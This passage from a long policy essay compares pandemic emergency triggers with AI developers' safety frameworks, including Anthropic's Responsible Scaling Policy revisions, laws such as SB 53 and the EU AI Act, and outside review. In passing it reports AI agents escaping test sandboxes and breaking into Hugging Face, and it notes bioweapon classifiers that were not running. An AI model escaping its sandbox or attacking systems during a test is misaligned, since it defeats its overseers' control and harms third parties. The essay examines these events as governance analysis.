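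His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Sensitive plans could be shared only with those who need them.

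For the Hugging Face break-in, such a file might have settled who at OpenAI could shut down every agent at once, whom to call at the company under attack, and which agency would warn other possible targets. Routine questions like these are best answered beforehand. But a registry could easily become another set of plans that nobody is ready to carry out. In the UK's Exercise Alice, officials wrote down 12 sensible actions but assigned them to nobody. Hallett found "reams of documentation" on emergency planning but no test and trace system that could be scaled up.

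Mengesha proposes incentives to guard against this. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and they could post a bond that they would forfeit if their own trigger was met and they failed to act. He expects resistance, because the benefits of preparation are spread across society while each company bears its own costs, and because companies like to keep their options open. The bond is the most promising part, but it would work only where outsiders can tell that a trigger has been met. For most capability thresholds, they still depend on the developer to tell them. Drills need less agreement, and an authority could begin by phoning the people named in the plans one weekend, without warning, and asking them to show that they can do what they have promised.

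## Making sure the trigger is obeyed

Even if a threshold is well placed and has the right response attached, the people in charge may ignore it because by then obeying it means losing money, votes or market share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and the WHO tried different ways of getting triggers obeyed. A German law imposed restrictions automatically, and Australia's leaders relied on a political agreement. The White House published criteria that state governors were free to ignore, and the WHO's emergency alarm depended on its director-general's judgement.

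### Germany's emergency brake

Germany used the same threshold twice, first as an agreement and then as a law. On 3 March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake" that would return a district to its winter restrictions if it had more than 100 new weekly infections per 100,000 people for three days running. Infections passed that level in much of the country later that month, but several states interpreted the agreement loosely, and Merkel criticised them on television. In April parliament put the threshold into federal law to end what Medical Xpress (2021) described as a tug of war between Berlin and the states.

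The German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021) explains that, under the legal version, fixed measures began two days after a district had exceeded 100 for three days in a row. A household could meet only one other person, hotels, restaurants and most leisure venues closed, and people needed a good reason to be out between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Above 150, non-essential shops could no longer admit customers by appointment, and above 165 schools stopped teaching in person. The restrictions ended two days after a district had spent five days in a row below 100, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act*.

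No minister or mayor had to make a decision. Once the national public health institute published the figures, the measures applied directly by law, according to a document from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament. When the brake began on 24 April, the same rules took effect in every district and city above the threshold, about 351 of them according to IamExpat's *New "emergency brake" corona restrictions apply from Saturday in Germany*.

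An automatic rule is harder for citizens to challenge. Kiessling (2021), a legal scholar who advised parliament on the bill, recommended against a law that applies automatically because it would create legal uncertainty and restrict people's access to the courts. An ordinary administrative court can suspend a state's decree, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can overturn a federal law. That court announced on 30 November 2021 that it had rejected the complaints against the brake's curfews and contact restrictions (*Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions*, 2021). Parliament had let the brake expire five months earlier, at the end of June (IamExpat).

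### Whether the brake slowed the virus

The law got the states to comply, but its effect on infections is less certain. *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek et al., 2021) compared three periods across states and age groups. Cases grew exponentially in the second half of March, grew more slowly from Easter until 24 April, and then fell steeply at a similar rate almost everywhere. Hamburg had imposed strict contact limits and a curfew three weeks before the law, which made no significant difference there. Before the law, cases had also grown more slowly in states with strict contact rules than in states with moderate ones. Both findings suggest that the restrictions helped.

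But the slowdown began about three weeks before the brake. Covid-Simulator (2021), a German modelling project, estimated that on 21 April each infected person was infecting 0.975 others on average, so the epidemic was already shrinking slightly. By 2 June it put the figure at 0.59 and credited vaccination as well as the brake. Schuppert and colleagues reply that vaccination had little effect on people aged 15 to 59 in those weeks, and that the spring was too cold and wet for the weather to explain the decline. However, most of the country came under the law on the same day, which left researchers few places to compare.

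The curfew was the most disputed measure and has the weakest evidence behind it. *MODUS COVID Bericht* (MODUS-COVID, 2021) found that the brake did not change the number of night-time outings in Berlin, although people's overall activity fell. In Cologne, which introduced its own curfew on 16 April, night-time outings fell that month. *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention* (de Haas, Götz and Heim, 2022) studied the state of Hesse during the previous wave, when some counties had a curfew on top of measures that applied everywhere, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. The federal law still imposed the curfew on every district above 100, because an automatic trigger imposes all its measures, including those that do little.

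### Australia's vaccination targets

In August 2021 Australia's prime minister and state leaders agreed on a plan to move away from lockdowns. Once 70% of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses, lockdowns would become less likely, and at 80% governments would use only highly targeted ones. A state could move to the next phase once both it and the country as a whole had reached the vaccination threshold. The plan had no legal force, because the states controlled their own health orders and could close their borders.

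New South Wales, in lockdown since June, began to reopen on 11 October. The state had passed 70% vaccination, but the country as a whole did so more than a week later, so the state moved before the plan allowed. Western Australia, which had almost no infections and a closed border that most of its voters liked, reached 80% in December. It set 5 February 2022 as its opening date, then postponed the opening to 3 March because of the new Omicron variant. That was nearly three months after the plan allowed it to open. Both states probably did what was popular locally.

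Western Australia's delay is also an argument for allowing governments to override a trigger. The targets were based on modelling of the Delta variant, but Omicron infected vaccinated people much more easily. An automatic rule would have opened the border just after that modelling became outdated, whereas the state used the extra weeks to give third doses. Australia recorded about 2,200 COVID-19 deaths in the first two years of the pandemic and about 10,000 in 2022, but the increase doesn't show that the targets were too low, since Omicron would have reached most Australians eventually.

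It is equally hard to say how far the targets encouraged vaccination. The share of people aged 16 and over with two doses rose from about 20% at the end of July to 80% in early November, but large outbreaks in Sydney and Melbourne, new vaccine supplies and employers' mandates all contributed to the rise.

### The American reopening criteria

On 16 April 2020 the White House published criteria for lifting restrictions in three phases. Before each phase, a state needed 14 days of declining reports of COVID-like symptoms, and 14 days of declining cases or a declining share of positive tests. Its hospitals also had to be able to treat every patient without crisis measures. Governors held the legal power to reopen, and President Trump told them they would call their own shots. The next day he urged his followers on Twitter to "LIBERATE" Minnesota, Michigan and Virginia.

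Georgia reopened gyms and hairdressers on 24 April. On 7 May *The New York Times* reported that more than half of the states easing restrictions did not meet the administration's criteria for doing so. Those states faced no consequences, and the administration did little to defend its criteria.

Cases surged in June and July, especially in the South and West, and Texas closed its bars again. The states clearly ignored the criteria, but nobody knows how many infections resulted. Georgia's cases stayed roughly level for weeks after it reopened, and people's own caution also mattered a great deal. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the University of Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring areas with different rules. They found that customer visits to businesses had fallen by 60 percentage points, and that legal orders accounted for only 7 of them.

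### The WHO's emergency declaration

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare an emergency if an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. All three conditions require judgement. In January 2020 the WHO's emergency committee was divided, which delayed the declaration by about a week. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 in 2021, thought the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. But it was more critical of what governments did after the declaration, and called February a lost month because so many of them chose to wait and see. Countries don't have to follow the recommendations that come with a declaration.

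Ebola in Congo is an example of the inconsistency that Mullen and colleagues (2020) found in past committees' public statements. In June 2019, after the virus had reached Uganda, the committee still advised against a declaration. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was "really nothing to gain" and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might restrict travel and trade. The treaty's criteria don't include whether a declaration would be useful, but the members were also judging whether they liked the consequences. The WHO declared the emergency a month later.

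Countries amended the regulations in 2024 to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force in September 2025. It covers a communicable disease that requires enhanced international action, has spread widely, is exceeding the capacity of health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. For the last three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the WHO can act before the worst has happened. The amendment gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning that it lacked in March 2020. However, the director-general still decides whether to declare a pandemic emergency, and the United States rejected the amendments. The new level also does nothing to speed up the declaration of the existing, lower-level emergency.

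| Trigger | Threshold | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, April 2021 | More than 100 weekly infections per 100,000 people for three days | Nobody beyond the published count | About 351 districts and cities came under the same rules |
| Australia, August 2021 | 70% and 80% of people aged 16 and over with two doses | State leaders | New South Wales moved early and Western Australia late |
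| United States, April 2020 | 14 days of decline, with enough hospital capacity | State governors | Most reopening states missed the criteria |
| WHO | Three described conditions | The director-general, advised by a committee | A declaration about a week late, which many governments then ignored |

AI capability thresholds are most like the WHO's conditions, because someone has to judge whether a described ability is present. But in AI, that person usually works for the company that would be worse off if the answer were yes.

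### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the security was inadequate, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the original until the security standard was in place.

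A footnote to the policy also contained an escape clause. If another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act. GovAI points out that the 2023 version of the clause was narrower, applying only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's board could also change the whole policy at any time, after consulting a trust set up to represent the company's public mission.

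The February rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), removed the general promise and left two situations in which Anthropic says it would delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

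Neither condition covers a close race among several companies whose safeguards vary in quality, which is roughly the situation in late 2026. Anthropic also acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a condition applies.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that one company pausing alone would not stop AI development. If careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the decision. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money.

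Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, which might still have made it worthwhile. He expects the evidence to stay ambiguous for a long time, and thinks a company that paused during that time would look deluded to most people. He does not rule out a pause under other circumstances, but says he can't define them well enough in advance to promise one.

His most interesting argument is that the policy put pressure on Anthropic's honesty about its own models. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds for weapons or AI research within two years. The policy then seemed to require security that could withstand state-backed attacks, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that might last years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He reports "an enormous amount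 of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

This argument is worth taking seriously, because the WHO's committee was in a similar position over Ebola. The problem exists in any framework where the same people judge the evidence and bear the consequences. But a company can solve it without removing the consequences, by asking outsiders to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, just as the German government left the count to a health institute. Karnofsky sees difficulties with this too. An outside reviewer would need access to highly sensitive information, the company would have little recourse against an unfair verdict, and few qualified people have no ties to the industry or its staff.

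He also argues that impossible targets motivate people less than hard ones. The requirement to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) got many departments working together because they could see how to meet it. The higher security levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope to have enough time. He compares this to a runner who does better aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The argument for adding nearer goals is convincing, but a company could add them and keep the distant ones.

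### The critics' case

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but he complains that people had understood it as binding. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition at any time.

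Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher whom Habryka quotes, rejects this use of his words. He was answering a claim that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause. It did, and he had not claimed that the policy would never change. He also says that he always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and his 2024 primer on if-then commitments did suggest escape clauses. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

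*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of the criticism. In it, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that a commitment is only useful if others can rely on it in unfavourable conditions. He says Anthropic used this commitment to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If he is right about the argument for voluntary promises, the commitment did harm even though nobody ever tested it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the early policies were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that if-then rules could work. He admits that he and others made the commitments sound firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement.

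Mowshowitz notes that the old escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without protections, but under the new policy Anthropic may cross first. He worries that a less careful competitor will become an excuse for almost any release, and that other companies will find it easier to refuse burdens that Anthropic has refused. Another critic in the same post, I.M.J. McInnis, objects that Karnofsky treats political will as something outside anyone's control. McInnis argues that Anthropic's chief executive has influence over it and has often used that influence to disparage a pause.

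GovAI's reviewers were mostly negative about the policy change at first, because dropping the promise to stop made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting such risks and carries on will attract much less attention than one that breaks a promise to stop. The reviewers became more positive after weighing the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an honest change to either, and valued the new public reports that came with it. They still think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

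GovAI also fears that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports. But escape clauses were common before February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. A developer that later weakens its framework may cite Anthropic, but it may have wanted to weaken it anyway.

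### Pauses without a promise

Events later in 2026 partly supported both sides. Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. In August, OpenAI slowed Astra under its own framework while its competitors did not slow down. The delay was short, so it does not show that a company would hold out for a year, but OpenAI did accept a real disadvantage because of a threshold it had written.

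In November Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, based on a forecast. The February rewrite had made a compulsory pause much less likely, because such a finding could now force a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or if every competitor with a similar model had strong safeguards. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candour has few consequences for it, though METR's assessment and the company's duties to its future shareholders may also have influenced the declaration. Because the declaration obliged Anthropic to do so little, it was also less useful to everyone else.

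Anthropic's later pause in the general release of new advanced models shows that a company can stop without having promised to. Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, and it is too early to tell whether this pause qualifies. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and nobody outside Anthropic could have planned on this one. A commitment helps rivals, customers and governments largely because it lets them predict what the company will do.

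A company that can't make an unconditional promise can still make a conditional one easier to rely on. The condition should be something outsiders can check, such as a named competitor releasing a model above a stated score without published safeguards. The company should also say who may invoke the escape clause, how soon they must announce it and when it lapses. METR's original advice from 2023 partly covered this. A company that invoked the clause was supposed to tell its employees, board and government explicitly that its work was no longer safe.

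### What the law enforces

The obvious answer to the problem of rivals is a law that binds all of them. Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies", but he sees no sign of regulation that would require a pause or specific ambitious safeguards. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to keep promises they wrote themselves.

| Rule | Who sets the thresholds | What the authorities can enforce |
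|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting honestly |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | The law, for which models count as a systemic risk | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, with powers to restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the code's requirements | A promise to proceed only if the developer judges the risks acceptable |
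| US government action, June 2026 | No published threshold | Withdrawal of particular models |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, but it does not set those thresholds. It also requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping a promise to pause, though the state could penalise a company that broke such a promise while it was still on the company's website.

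An early dispute showed how much enforcement depends on wording. *Fortune* reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. If a regulator enforces each company's own text, the company with the vaguest framework has the least to fear. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of detail.

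New York came closer to setting a legal limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have given the courts a standard that no developer could rewrite, though judges would have had to decide what "unreasonable" means for a technology few of them understand.

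The EU goes furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, regardless of their own frameworks. Crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations brings a model under these duties but does not by itself forbid anything. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, whose signatories promise not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They define the acceptable level themselves, but the Commission can dispute their reasoning. This arrangement is the nearest existing equivalent to a binding promise to pause. Meta declined to sign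 the code but is still bound by the Act.

### The American intervention of June 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but in June 2026 its government showed that it could stop a release. In an executive order that month, the government called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not intend to require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

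The intervention shows that a government can make a leading developer stop. It also reduces the competitive problem, since a government can restrain several companies at once. But it lacks most of what makes a trigger useful. Developers don't know which result would lead to a withdrawal, so they can't build the safeguards in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangements. American AI developers have to wait for the government to contact them, whereas Germany's districts could look up the day's figure and know two days ahead which rules would apply.

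## Revising the framework without weakening it

California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework. Developers need some freedom to do so, because a plan goes out of date if nobody revises it. But nobody else can rely on a plan that its owner can change at will. The British government left its pandemic strategy unchanged for the eight years before COVID-19, while Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years.

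### A strategy with no expiry date

The 2011 strategy had no deadline for review. Officials meant to "refresh" it in 2018 and again in 2019 but never finished. They planned only minor changes, so the new version would still have assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic. Hallett calls the strategy outdated and finds that the government "virtually abandoned" it as soon as COVID-19 arrived.

Vallance has proposed that such plans carry an expiry date. If the 2011 strategy had been given five years, it would have lapsed in November 2016, nine months after Exercise Alice and one month after Exercise Cygnus. Officials would have had to write its replacement while the results of both exercises were fresh. When the government later moved staff to Brexit work, ministers would have known they were leaving the country without a valid strategy.

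An expiry date does not guarantee a serious review, because busy officials can renew a plan by changing little more than the date. Expiry is also a rather weak threat to a government, which can hardly go without a plan. An AI developer can strengthen the threat by promising that once its framework expires, it will release no new model until it has renewed the framework, so that a late renewal delays its own releases.

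### Nine versions of one policy

A revision can correct a mistake or fill a gap, clarify an ambiguous passage, or relax a requirement. The main changes Anthropic has made since September 2023 fall into these groups roughly as follows:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for automating AI research | Progress could outpace its ability to assess risks | Correction |
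| 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Deadlines were making teams rush | Relaxation |
| 2.0 | No fixed sixfold safety buffer | Nobody can yet predict the right buffer with confidence | Relaxation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Correction |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels | Relaxation |
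| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are likelier | Relaxation |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | A lone pause could leave careless rivals in front | Relaxation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Clarification |
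| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None in the changelog | Correction |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | To match the danger better | Correction |
| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all with regular clearance | Sensitive information in a growing company | Relaxation |
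| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | It already did so | Correction |

Most of the relaxations had a sensible reason. For example, Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or try a problem several times and keep the best answer. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker than it is, which is a good reason to give testers more time.

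The right interval between tests depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 1.8-fold between six-monthly tests. At the more recent doubling time of three and a half months, it grows 3.3-fold. A relaxation that was reasonable in 2024 can therefore become dangerous even if the policy's wording stays the same. The current policy partly makes up for this. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days.

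The change of May 2025 is harder to defend because of its timing. Until then, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak could give them that access more easily than a theft could. That may be right, but outsiders had at most eight days to question it before the standard applied.

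A clarification can also relax a requirement. Until a clarification in April 2026, someone could have argued that doubling researchers' productivity met the threshold for automated research, even if progress sped up much less. In July, Anthropic also excluded cases where progress would have slowed to half its usual pace and AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the trend may continue at a steady rate, and Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

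Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose these changes to the board. Anthropic has to publish each new version and a record of what changed by the day the version takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

### Planning for assumptions to fail

Some planners specialise in "deep uncertainty", where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. They try to decide in advance which discoveries should change a plan, so that revising the plan is part of following it and less of a retreat.

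James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed one such method, assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the threat behind most of the army's plans was disappearing. Planners search an existing plan for assumptions that are "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would need major changes without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail. One way to find such assumptions is to look for confident statements about what "will" happen. For each assumption, the planners choose signposts (events that would show it is failing), shaping actions to make failure less likely, and hedging actions to prepare for it.

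| Assumption | Signpost | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop a respiratory pandemic (UK, 2011) | Another country stops an outbreak by tracing and isolation | Prepare to expand laboratories and tracing |
| Doctors will have drugs to protect patients' contacts (UK, 2011) | A dangerous virus with no treatment crosses borders | Plan sick pay and support for people in quarantine |
| Testing a model is safe (OpenAI, early 2026) | An agent leaves its sandbox | Monitor every test |

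Both British signposts appeared in 2003 with SARS, eight years before officials wrote the strategy. METR described agents breaking out of sandboxes the month before the Hugging Face break-in. These assumptions are easier to find in hindsight, and the method doesn't help with an assumption that nobody notices.

Anthropic had an assumption of this kind, that every conversation passes through the classifiers it relied on to block requests about biological weapons. For eleven months, the classifiers were not running on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The contractors had 133 million conversations without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published a risk assessment in February 2026, during that period, and later explained that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk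 surface". A list of assumptions would have helped only if somebody had thought to include the one about classifiers. Comparing the number of conversations with the number of classifier checks might have worked better, because a difference of millions should lead someone to ask why.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) adds a map of alternatives. Every measure works only up to some point, such as a certain rise in sea level. Planners estimate that point for each measure, work out which measures could follow it, and check that an early choice does not rule out a later one they might need. They then take the date when the current measure is expected to stop working and subtract the time the next one takes to build, which gives the latest date for a decision. This applies the same lead-time calculation to a whole sequence of responses.

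London's flood planners use this approach. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed 307 people in England, the Thames Barrier took 29 years to come into operation, so the Environment Agency has to plan a successor before the barrier starts to fail. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, keeps several options open, including improving the barrier or building a new one further downstream. Staff track ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and review the whole plan every ten years. At the 2023 review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The change did not mean the old plan had failed, because the planners had always expected the dates to move.

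A developer could draw a similar map for protecting its models' weights. Its current controls might be enough against criminals but not against a foreign state. If a more secure data centre takes two years to build, the developer has to start two years before it expects to have a model that such a state would go to great lengths to steal. It should also keep open the other path on the map, which is to stop training before that point, in case the data centre is late. The comparison has limits. The sea rises by millimetres a year, and a ten-year review would be far too slow for AI. Anyone can also read a tide gauge, whereas most of the indicators for AI are inside the company.

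### Risk Reports

For regular review, Anthropic uses the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones. For each danger, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where its practice has departed from what the previous report described, and consider whether decisions made since then still seem reasonable.

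The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, recounts that the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" because of the contractor platforms.

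Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this correction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says he was sceptical of such reports until he found that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet. But as GovAI cautions, the reports still rely mostly on the company's own word. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each report, and the board and the trust usually hear of it afterwards. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway.

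### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based its November declaration on a forecast rather than on a particular model, so it is unclear whether the review requirement now applies.

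METR has reviewed parts of both reports regardless, on widely varying terms. For February's report, it wrote one review of the text as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The second, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, suggests that criticism was already changing the report. But that review covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic already had one, Claude Mythos Preview.

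Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto does some harm, because the public would never hear of a review that a company blocked, and so cannot tell how much to infer from the reviews that are published.

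METR had much better access for its other review of the August report, which covered automated research. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether the omissions affected the findings. METR's accompanying assessment also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

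In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei describes them as embedded evaluators with access like an employee's and wants a law to require them at every leading developer. Permanent access should shorten the delay between a new model and its first outside review. But inspectors who spend years inside a company can come to share its outlook, a known risk in banking and aviation. Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the developer pay them would reduce that risk.

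Access alone gives a reviewer no influence over what happens next. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the July models, Anthropic's view prevailed. A framework could instead require the minimum safeguards whenever a qualified reviewer with full access cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and keep them in place until the two sides agree.

### Floors, surprises and published reasons

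A framework can combine a fixed trigger with judgement by making the required response a minimum, so that the person in charge may add restrictions but not remove any. In Australia's reopening, this rule would have allowed Western Australia to delay but not New South Wales to start early. The managers of the World Bank's cash window could likewise do more than the trigger required, but not less.

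The drawback of a floor is that nobody can dismiss an obvious false alarm. A developer needs a quick way to clear false alarms, or its staff will learn to avoid tests that might set off the alarm. Repeating the test independently is safer than letting a manager waive the result, because the manager may be under pressure to ship the model.

A surprising test result should prompt an early review, but almost any result looks predictable in hindsight, so staff need to record a forecast before each test. Suppose they forecast each score as a range that they are 90% sure will contain it. Over 20 independent tests, about two scores should fall outside their ranges. If the forecasts are sound, six or more will fall outside only about 1% of the time, so six or more misses are a good reason to re-examine the framework's assumptions. A single surprise is enough if it concerns safety, such as an agent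 contacting a system it was not supposed to.

Published reasons let outsiders judge a departure from the plan. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this well for the company's safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the people who earn rewards for reporting them through its bug bounty programme. The archive keeps the goal's original wording, its target date of 1 January 2027 and Anthropic's "moderate confidence" of success next to the completion date of 6 October 2026, so a reader could have seen if Anthropic had quietly made the goal easier.

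If a developer explains a change only on the day it takes effect, no one can object beforehand. A notice period would give employees, customers and reviewers time to object, and it need apply only to relaxations, since there is no reason to delay a stricter rule. Critics could reply that requirements would accumulate if they were harder to relax than to add, and that developers would promise less in the first place. Anthropic's three-month testing deadline is a fair example of a strict rule that seems to have made the work worse, but a 60-day notice period would not have prevented Anthropic from changing it.

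### Replaying past events

Before adopting a threshold, a developer can apply it to past events to see when it would have been triggered and what would have followed. If British planners had done this with SARS, they would have seen that their strategy depended on drugs that did not exist and abandoned the methods that had worked against SARS.

Applied to the events of 2025 and 2026, two possible rules for AI look like this:

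| Event | Rule A: safeguards before release if a test shows danger | Rule B: monitoring for every test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | No help, since the test comes first | Staff could have seen the attack begin |
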